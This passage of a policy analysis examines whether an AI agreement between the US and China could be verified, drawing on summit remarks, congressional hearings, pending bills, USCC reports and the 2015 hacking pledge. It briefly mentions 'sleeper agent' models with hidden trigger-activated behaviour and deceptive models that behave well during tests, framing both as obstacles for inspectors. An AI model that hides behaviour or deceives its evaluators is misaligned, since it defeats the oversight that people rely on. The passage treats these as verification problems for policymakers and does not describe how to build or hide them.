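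Bessent was well placed to know what the presidents had discussed. He was the lead American official on relations with China and had worked on the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he does not run the armed forces, and Frudd's report for The Epoch Times quotes no confirmation from the Pentagon. The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for comment before publication.

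The Pentagon's view matters because the promise would bind the United States too. On 30 September, seven weeks before Shenzhen, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Bessent's words on CNBC leave unclear whether the promise covers every military decision that AI makes or only major operations. The new command might have to limit some of its weapons under the broader reading, but could probably carry on as planned under the narrower one.

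Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that this vagueness could be dangerous. The Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. Without clear limits on which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thought that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios would be a practical way to define the promise. For example, if officers from both countries could agree that a person must approve an attack on a ship but not the interception of an incoming missile, a later inquiry could apply that rule, though it would still be hard to verify in peacetime.

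Trump described the result of the summit more loosely. He told reporters at the White House on 20 November that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. He had announced only an intention to agree, so there was nothing yet to verify. This was still a change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI as it was.

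### The reasons they gave

Trump, Bessent and Sacks did not argue in any of these remarks that an AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify. Vance and Kratsios had not argued this in their main speeches on AI in 2025 either, but they may have commented on verification elsewhere in 2026, as may Secretary of State Marco Rubio or Jay Clayton, another Trump official. Rubio's opinion would be especially relevant because the Secretary of State has a legal role in verification.

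Trump usually gave the race as his reason. He repeated it even while announcing the joint guardrails, telling reporters to remember that "whoever wins SI wins". Racing is compatible with joint guardrails if they slow both countries equally or slow neither, but he did not say which he had in mind.

By November Trump had also raised the issue of cost, telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reported. A shared limit could meet that condition. Trump did not make proof of Chinese compliance a condition, though he probably would have asked for checks first if he had thought unverified promises were worthless. He may have assumed that the guardrails would be too modest to need checks.

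He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. That position, like Kratsios's speech at the UN, does not rule out an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI almost completely good but said "we have to watch it".

The administration's actions suggest more distrust than its speeches do. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent was negotiating with China about AI at the time.

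To enforce the new rule, American officials must find out who is renting chips in other countries, and Chinese customers could use foreign companies to conceal their identities. As with the earlier export controls, much of that work would also help verify a compute cap.

### After Shenzhen

It is not publicly known what the SI Dialogue achieved in November, or whether it held a full session. The experts VOA consulted beforehand expected little. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them. Others would have counted a first exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices as a success.

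Trump and Xi could meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had stripped down the G20's agenda and was treating the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet. The Straits Times reported that a fourth meeting was still expected as of early November.

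Miami would be an obvious place for the two governments to publish an agreed text of the military understanding. One sentence would be enough to show whether China had promised what Bessent described, and whether the promise covers every military decision or only major operations. The governments could also agree on how serious an incident must be before they use the incident channel, which their technical staff will need to know before they can send or expect a report. Neither step would let the United States verify what China was doing with AI, but both would clarify what China had promised.

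## Members of Congress, 2023 to 2026

Members of Congress disagree about an AI agreement with China, but not along party lines. In May 2026 a Republican senator welcomed talks with Beijing that a Democratic colleague thought unwise. Some members have asked for a "verifiable" agreement, which Trump and his officials did not do in their main public remarks. Few of these members have said how anyone would verify it. By that autumn the division looked more partisan, because the most prominent calls for a treaty came from Democrats and from Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them.

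### Markey on promises that expire

On the day Biden met Xi at Woodside in November 2023, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was promoting a bill to keep a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. He said the country needed laws because nothing Xi told Biden was "binding on the next two presidents". Markey and Representative Ted Lieu wanted to pass the bill, called the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Four Republican representatives supported it, according to The Washington Times.

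Markey was worried that a later president could drop an American promise, a problem that verifying both countries' compliance would not solve. A law would make the promise harder to drop, but it would not help Washington check the software in China's nuclear command system. Markey made none of the three arguments against an agreement.

His point matters to Beijing, which has to judge whether an American commitment will survive an election. China can read a statute and would know if Congress repealed it, but it could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying the law. Congress later wrote a related principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025.

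### What the House committee asked

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examines American competition with the party. At a hearing on 25 June 2025, its members paid little attention to verification even when a witness raised it (hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

Most of the members talked about winning the AI race. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called AI "the space race of the 21st century". Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". He expected that whichever country built superintelligence first would set the rules for everyone else. This is about the strongest argument for racing, because if he is right, a country that accepts a limit and then loses the race would lose almost everything.

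Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that there were two races. The first was for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted the United States to win it. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He said the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable AI appeared imminent, and that there could be room to discuss guardrails "if we can figure out appropriate verification measures".

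Beall treated verification as a problem to solve before making an agreement. None of the 16 members present asked him what the verification measures might be.

Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, said American rules were not enough because his main concern was China, and he called for "a Geneva convention-like agreement" to limit the most extreme uses of AI. He asked Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, which rules should be non-negotiable. Mahnken replied that "we are so far from that" because nobody knew how AI would develop. His reply was about timing and left open whether China would comply or whether anyone could verify that it had.

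Moulton compared an AI agreement to the Geneva Conventions, which mostly govern how armies behave in war. Evidence of a violation often appears only afterwards, from victims and witnesses. A similar rule for AI weapons might help to punish an unlawful attack but would give little warning of one. Moulton also accepted part of the race argument, saying it would be "hard to regulate from behind". He saw an American lead as a way to get an agreement.

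Another exchange showed how difficult some agreements would be to check, though it was not about a treaty. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said developers could build in a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase. He estimated that a team at his company would need a month to test one model for this. An inspector enforcing a ban on dangerous abilities would have to do a similar search, possibly with less access and against a developer trying to hide something.

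Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside experts should have to check high-risk AI at American companies. Clark thought it was too early to require this because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on tests if they wanted to limit what models can do, and they would start with much less trust.

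Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall suggested AI that can design its own successors. Clark said American intelligence agencies urgently needed the resources to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI research. Washington would need to know this with or without an agreement, and it is much of what a verifier would look for.

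A House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January 2026 also focused on the AI race with China. It shared its title with *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony from FDD, a Washington think tank.

On 16 April the Select Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American AI. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), Moolenaar cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case that the Justice Department had announced the month before. *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) contains some of the Democrats' exchanges with witnesses. Nobody discussed an agreement with Beijing in those exchanges.

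André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, asked whether China would be as careful as Anthropic, which had just decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because hackers could use it to find flaws in critical systems. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, answered that China already made its researchers report software flaws to the government before publishing them. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, complained that China had "no guardrails", but also worried that the United States was giving up its role in international bodies that oversee AI.

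Alperovitch (2026) began his written testimony with "We are in a race". But Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told the committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers wanted to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government services. He said they were not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

If Chan is right, Beijing would give up less by accepting a cap on the largest training runs than Torres's argument implies, and would have less reason to cheat. But he acknowledged that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about general intelligence, and Chinese leaders could become interested if it began to look achievable. An agreement that relied on their current lack of interest would need checks for that reason alone.

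### Three senators on the Beijing talks

On 13 May 2026, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complained that the administration had not consulted Congress about a possible deal (*Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026)). After the trip, three senators gave Semafor their opinions of the planned AI talks, but none mentioned verification.

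Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. He also saw the two countries as "more competing than cooperating", but he did not say that the United States should refuse limits in order to win.

Blumenthal's fear of theft would be a problem for verification as well as talks, because inspectors could learn far more in an American data centre than diplomats could in a meeting.

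James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's plan. He wanted the two countries to discuss "parameters, just so there is some kind of international agreement", and he thought AI would threaten both Chinese and American culture. He made none of the three arguments. His reasoning is closer to the case for parallel restraint, in which each country limits AI because it fears the effects at home.

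Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, was "not opposed" to talks but wanted to know more. He made none of the three arguments either. He was cautious about an undefined proposal, and the administration had then published very little about what it wanted.

Khanna, who had become the Select Committee's senior Democrat, shared Blumenthal's concern about theft but reached a different conclusion, and by September 2026 he was calling for inspections. In a June transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), he called it "undisputed" that China had stolen intellectual property from American manufacturers. He had visited China in September 2025 with Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, and afterwards listed AI safety among the trip's main subjects, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with 'economic patriotism' agenda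 to lead Democrats* (2026).

### A pause first, or a treaty first

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill went further than the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for on 12 September.

Sanders told a conference in Washington on 15 September that Trump and Xi should negotiate an AI treaty. He pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had reached a nuclear arms agreement despite their political differences, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). The example is a good reply to the argument that the US and China distrust each other too much to reach an agreement. It is a weaker reply to the argument that an AI agreement couldn't be verified, because inspectors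 could count missiles but have no way to count how intelligent a model is.

The scheduled speakers included Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blumenthal evidently took the dangers of AI seriously, but in May he had not thought talking to China was a good way to deal with them. Sanders also arranged a private briefing on AI risks for senators of both parties the next day, and the speakers included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026).

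Casar told a Politico event that week that he wanted an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. But he would not wait for a treaty, and thought an American pause would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. He said a pause would also slow China down, because Chinese companies train their models on American ones.

At the same event, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American AI and expect China to do the same out of goodwill. This is largely JD Vance's worry about pausing alone, with some distrust of China added. It is a fair objection to Casar's pause, but it does not apply to his treaty, which would not rely on Chinese goodwill.

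If Casar is right that a pause would slow China, the United States could safely stop first. The formula used earlier for Vance's argument gives a rough test of that claim. Mahmood, an AI policy director at the America First Policy Institute who testified in April, put China about seven months behind. Suppose that estimate is correct and that American companies would need a month to restart.

| Length of American pause | Speed of Chinese work | American lead afterwards |
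|---|---|---|
| Six months | Normal | None |
| One year | Normal | Six months behind |
| One year | Half of normal | None |
| One year | A quarter of normal | Three months |

During a year-long pause, the United States would stay ahead only if Chinese progress fell below half its normal speed, which seems unlikely. Chan testified that distillation, which means copying the outputs of stronger models, can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories were making genuine innovations. Casar is probably right that a pause would slow China somewhat, but a long pause would still be risky without a treaty.

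Khanna put most of his effort into the treaty. On 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, he held an online hearing on the need for a "binding, enforceable, and verifiable" agreement, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Latest News*. All eleven Democrats on the committee urged Trump to make AI a central topic of the meeting. Khanna's own statement that day was more specific: "We urgently need an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

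Khanna's statement is one of the clearest calls for verification by any member of Congress. He did not say in it what inspectors would examine, or whether Chinese inspectors would visit American companies. The second question would be awkward for him because he represents Silicon Valley. The summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel, but no inspections. On 29 September the committee's Democrats reported that Khanna was pressing leading Chinese AI companies on the issue.

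### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop work on advanced AI until the department had enough staff and issued safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train or modify advanced models, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

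The new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office also lists coordination with allies and export controls as ways to stop other countries from building superintelligence. Export controls would give the United States another option if China refused to sign an agreement, though they might also make China less willing to negotiate.

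If China accepted the same rules, verifying the pause would be very different from verifying the ban. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department could adjust each year. An American regulator could enforce the pause at home by demanding records from companies. Monitoring compliance in China from outside would be much harder, because a training run of that size can fit into a site too small for satellites to detect reliably. A treaty with the bill's threshold would therefore depend on chip counts and inspectors.

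The ban on superintelligence depends on what a system can do. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also ban systems with warning signs such as the capacity to modify their own functions or deceive people. A verifier would have to test the models, and a deceptive model might behave well during the test. Even the developer might not know what the model can do. The sponsors could reasonably reply that a compute limit would catch most dangerous systems before anyone had to test them, but the limit would catch fewer as algorithms improve.

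Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. They and Casar might support the same treaty but disagree about whether the pause should come before it. Pausing first may leave American negotiators with less to offer, because China would already be getting the restraint it wanted. But if the pause waits for a treaty, American companies will continue to build the systems that the sponsors consider too dangerous while diplomats negotiate inspections.

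Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original supporters in the House, renewed the call in early November. She wrote that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Her timing reflected the Democrats' midterm victory, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* indicates. VOA reported that later that month she shared an essay by Meta's chief AI officer about the danger of losing control and added that action "can't wait until 2027". Like Markey in 2023, Ansari was asking for an American law, and in the quoted posts she does not say whether China would comply with an agreement.

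Guthrie expected even a bipartisan bill on AI guardrails to take until 2027, because he did not want to rush one through in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### The November report on Chinese models

On 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Moolenaar and House Homeland Security Committee chair Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation began in April and focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

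In their foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen accused Beijing of using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap with American AI. They compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which became common in American networks before Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. In the headings of their recommendations, they called for an American alternative, better information about which models companies are running, penalties for illicit copying, and work with allies, but did not mention an agreement with China.

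The foreword also suggests an answer to the question Carson asked in April. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had kept from general release. Because Zhipu had published the model, anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

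Zhipu was less cautious than Anthropic, but it did not break an international promise, because there was none to break. The release is therefore weak evidence that China would violate an agreement and better evidence that the two countries need one, since criminals could use the same model against Chinese banks and hospitals.

If China promised not to allow releases of downloadable models, Washington would know about a violation as soon as a model appeared online, but people would already have copied it. The chairmen noted that users can adapt and rename a downloaded model, and that tracing the resulting versions is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. To catch a violation in time, verifiers would need access to the company to check what it has built before it publishes.

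### What Congress could do

Congress can help, shape or block an agreement in several ways. So far its members have mostly used these powers to restrict Chinese access to American technology. The bills below are a fair sample.

| Bill | Purpose | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act | Keep a human in nuclear launch decisions | Under consideration in November 2023 |
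| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | Separate American AI from China, according to its title | Introduced in the Senate, January 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to report their location | Introduced by June 2025 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Keep federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models | Sponsors announced its introduction, June 2025 |
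| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Set up a process to deter Chinese theft of AI | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, April 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence and seek international agreements | Referred to committees in both chambers, September 2026 |

Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so sponsors of any still pending on 3 January 2027 will have to reintroduce them.

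The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) could coexist with a treaty, because two governments can separate their AI industries and still agree to limit them. The United States restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout their arms control negotiations. Moolenaar co-sponsored the model theft bill as part of what he called "American AI dominance" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). That bill could coexist with a treaty for the same reason.

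Moolenaar's Chip Security Act could help verify an AI agreement with China. He wants chips to report their location so that smugglers cannot divert them to China, and Beall testified that smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 there in 2024. A verifier counting China's chips would want much the same information. The count would miss Chinese-made chips, which China would have to declare itself. Those chips made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures in Chan's testimony.

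If the president negotiated a formal treaty, the Senate could approve it, reject it or attach conditions, such as a minimum level of inspection. Approval takes a two-thirds majority, so a treaty would need support from both parties. Trump and Biden instead made political commitments, which don't need Senate approval. A president can fairly easily make such a commitment about how he will run the armed forces, but a limit on private AI companies would probably need a law to enforce it.

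Inspections would probably require an act of Congress too. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a separate act in 1998 that set rules for international inspectors at private American chemical plants. Without a similar law for data centres, an American company could go to court to keep Chinese inspectors out, and Beijing would then be unlikely to admit American inspectors.

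Congress could also pay for the people and equipment that verification requires. Mahmood recommended $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Beall asked for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Both were thinking mainly of American security, but the same experts could judge evidence from China. Congress can also use its control of spending to obstruct cooperation. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China, and it could do the same to the agencies responsible for AI talks.

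A smaller step would be to amend the law requiring the Secretary of State to report on whether an arms control agreement can be verified, so that it clearly covers AI agreements. Marco Rubio or his successor would then have to give Congress a written judgment.

Congress can hold hearings without passing a law, but the majority party schedules them and decides which witnesses to compel. As the committee's senior Democrat, Khanna could organise his September event but could not force an official to attend. A committee chair could call Bessent and ask him under oath which military decisions Xi had agreed to leave to humans and how the United States would know if China stopped doing so.

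## The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 to 2026

The party leaders in the House and Senate appoint the USCC's twelve members, so its reports show what Republican and Democratic advisers on China can agree on. In 2024 they agreed that the United States should race to build AI as capable as people. Over the next two years they wrote more about chips, data and the spread of Chinese models, and they warned repeatedly that Beijing's actions did not match its words. Those warnings were an argument for distrusting China, but they concerned its conduct in general rather than an AI agreement. How much that argument should count against such an agreement depends on whether China kept its earlier promises and how Americans found out.

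### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

In its November 2024 report, the commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. They wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which puts an order ahead of others at the factory. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that they did not give a specific investment strategy.

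Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, explained the proposal to Reuters. He said countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power", and that "China is racing towards AGI".

Helberg did not offer evidence for the claim about China in those remarks, and later evidence is mixed. Kyle Chan told Congress in 2026 that Chinese policymakers mainly wanted to spread AI through the economy. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), by one of the commission's own analysts, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their models and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A company racing to build AGI would have reason not to publish its models, because rivals can study them,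 but it could publish some and keep its best one secret.

The Manhattan Project itself is a warning about this kind of evidence. The United States began it partly out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators following the armies into Europe found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. The original fear was reasonable, since nobody could check Germany's progress, but the episode shows that a country can enter a race because it has misjudged its rival and stay in it after learning the truth.

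Neither the recommendation nor Helberg's remarks to Reuters mentioned an agreement with China as an alternative. Both argued for racing China, and following the recommendation could make verification harder. An American government would probably be more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors to a national project with military priority than to a commercial data centre, and China would then have little reason to open its own sites.

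### A quieter year for AI in 2025

The commission presented its next report on 18 November 2025. In *Opening Statement*, Price (2025), the commission's chair, stressed that the report was again unanimous. AI was less prominent this time. USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists six hearings on subjects such as space, energy and manufacturing, none with AI in its title.

The recommendation most relevant to verification concerned export controls. The commissioners accused China of "systematic and persistent evasion" of American controls and sanctions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. They wanted Congress to consider merging several offices, including the Commerce Department's export control office and the Treasury's sanctions office, into a single agency. That agency would hold records that verifiers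 of a compute cap would also want.

However, chip smuggling is weak evidence that China would break an agreement. Beijing never accepted the American export controls and openly opposes them. A government may help its companies get around a rival's embargo and still keep a promise it made in its own interest. The smuggling is better evidence about whether an agreement could be verified, because it shows that large numbers of chips can cross borders without American officials stopping them.

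In USCC's *Chapter 2* (2025), the commissioners also wrote that China had tried to present itself as a responsible world leader while using military, economic and covert pressure on Taiwan and others. In *Opening Statement*, Schriver (2025), then the vice chair, said Beijing had "talked a big game about being a force for global stability". This gap between China's words and its conduct is a reason to discount its general statements about peace, but it is less useful for judging a specific commitment, because nobody can say exactly what a country must do to be "a force for global stability".

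### Meetings that China refused

In July 2026, commissioners went to China for the first time since 2019. According to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), they visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai and discussed AI and other subjects with Chinese officials, think tanks and businesspeople. Randall Schriver, by then the chair, said they had gone "to test our analysis against the ground truth".

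The delegation could not test all of it. Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice chair, said the delegation had failed to get many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading technology companies, "and that is itself a data point".

Kuiken did not say what the data point showed. Chinese companies had not promised the commission access, unlike a host that agrees to inspections and then turns inspectors away, and they had an obvious reason to stay away. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, said China sees the commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Its reports had recommended closer scrutiny of Chinese AI and supply chains, so a company that talked frankly would take a risk for little benefit. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) quotes Simon in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), which is otherwise hostile to the commission.

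American companies might react the same way to a delegation from the Chinese legislature. But the refusals suggest that Washington will not learn much about Chinese laboratories from voluntary visits. An agreement would have to specify which sites inspectors could enter and whom they could question.

In August the commission published a report on China's use of data. According to the report, American companies had largely exhausted the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting data that was not available on the web from factories and other businesses. Kuiken said his most important recommendation was a national data strategy.

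If the commission is right about data, it could object even to a compute cap that China obeyed. The cap would limit computing power, where the United States leads, but not China's use of its advantage in industrial data. A supporter could answer that factory data mainly improves robots and industrial software, while the cap is aimed at the largest general models. The commission's evidence fits that answer fairly well, since its main example was software for robots.

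### The report of November 2026

The commission released its next annual report on 18 November 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The commission could assess the May and September summits in the report, but not the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting.

In *미 의회 보고서, 중국의 미국 교란 및 글로벌 확장 가속화를 경고(Ⅰ)*, Gertz quotes the commission's 705-page report as saying that China had "sought to manage its diplomatic relationship with Washington" while continuing "destabilizing activities aimed at the United States". The commissioners listed cyber operations against critical infrastructure, influence campaigns that used AI, attempts to recruit American officials, and the harassment of Beijing's critics in the United States.

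Schriver also criticised "constructive strategic stability", a phrase from the Beijing summit. He said China's interpretation "emphasizes restraining the United States while China is free to pursue its strategic objectives" (Gertz, *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns(Ⅱ)*).

Schriver was criticizing a vague promise that each side can interpret to suit itself. A compute cap would be much harder to interpret that way, because the same number would bind both countries. His criticism is a good reason to avoid loose wording, including Bessent's wording for the military understanding, but it does not show that China would exceed a clear limit.

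The AI agreements reached in September did not forbid hacking or propaganda, so the activities on the commission's list did not break them. But the list shows that hostile operations continued despite better relations between the two countries' leaders, so a friendly summit is poor evidence that China is keeping a promise.

The commission made 30 recommendations in all. The ones on AI that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes would protect the United States without China's cooperation:

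- Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit before anyone used them for certain purposes, such as running critical infrastructure or handling sensitive personal data.
- Suppliers would have to disclose more about where a model came from.
- Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed.

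None of these proposes an agreement with China or a way to verify one. The security assessments would still let American experts practise a useful skill, finding hidden behaviour in downloaded Chinese models, without asking Beijing for access. They would learn nothing about models that Chinese companies did not release. The export rule serves the race argument, since it depends on whether American companies have enough capacity, not on what the Chinese buyer will do with the chips.

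The commission's findings on chips bear more directly on verification. The commissioners wrote that China was trying to evade export controls to obtain "the most advanced semiconductors that underpin its intelligentization drive" (quoted in Ta Nea, *Ο στρατός αναζητά προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia για οπλικά συστήματα τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, 2026). "Intelligentization" is the Chinese military's term for bringing AI into command, targeting and weapons. In May, Washington required Chinese chip buyers to certify that their use would be civilian. If the military wants these chips as badly as the commission believes, those certificates need checking after delivery.

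Chinese companies had also rented Nvidia chips remotely in third countries, including Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. A verifier who counted every chip in China would miss a training run in Malaysia, so an agreement would have to limit what Chinese and American companies compute anywhere. Rented sites might be easier to check than sites in China, because their owners have billing records that a foreign government could require them to show. But inspectors would need the consent of countries that had not negotiated the agreement.

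Helberg, Schriver and Kuiken did not discuss in these remarks whether an AI agreement could be verified. They argued against relying on Beijing because of its conduct, so its record on specific commitments is the better test of their argument.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The clearest example is a promise Xi made to Barack Obama in September 2015. Each government said it would not "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies.

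Private companies found the first evidence of trouble. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into a customer's network the day after the announcement. Most of the targets it identified over the next three weeks were technology and drug companies, which have more commercial secrets than military secrets. CrowdStrike had blocked the intrusions, so it could not prove what the hackers meant to take or who would have received it.

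Other evidence pointed the opposite way. By mid-2016 another security firm, FireEye, was seeing far fewer intrusions by groups based in China. But Xi's commitment cannot have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier, in 2014. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and China was reorganising its armed forces. Either might explain part of the fall.

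In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and the firms that manage their networks. Prosecutors alleged that the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated China's commitment. Beijing denied the accusation, and no American court has tried the two men.

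If Rosenstein was right, China broke a specific promise made by Xi, which supports the distrust argument more than any general complaint about Chinese conduct does. The same case shows that Americans could detect the breach without inspectors, because the thieves had to enter American networks and left traces there that victims could study. An illegal training run in a Chinese data centre would leave no such traces on American networks.

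Detecting the activity was also much quicker than judging it. CrowdStrike noticed suspicious activity within a day, but the Justice Department's charges came more than three years after the promise. Investigators had to establish who the hackers were, whether the state supported them and whether they stole for commercial advantage. A finding that took three years would be useless against a rival only months behind in AI, but a cap on training compute would avoid the question of motive, because a run above the cap breaks the agreement whatever its purpose.

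Catching a cheater does not necessarily deter the next attempt either, as the author illustrates with a simple calculation. Let G be what a country gains by cheating, C the penalty for being caught, and p the chance of being caught. If a country that is caught also loses its gain, cheating is a net loss on average once p exceeds G/(G + C). If it keeps the gain, p must exceed G/C.

| Penalty compared with the gain | Detection needed if the cheater loses the gain | Detection needed if the cheater keeps the gain |
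|---|---|---|
| Half | 67% | No rate is high enough |
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| Twice | 33% | 50% |
| Four times | 20% | 25% |

Hackers keep stolen secrets after the victim finds out, so the last column fits the 2015 promise. The two men charged in 2018 stayed out of American reach, so they faced little personal penalty. Washington imposed heavy tariffs on China that year, partly because of hacking, but it had many other complaints about Chinese trade. China could not expect the tariffs to end if it stopped hacking, which weakened them as a penalty for breaking the promise.

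An AI agreement could have the same weakness, because a country that trained a forbidden model would still have it after inspectors found out. Negotiators would need either a severe penalty or checks early enough to stop a training run before it finished.

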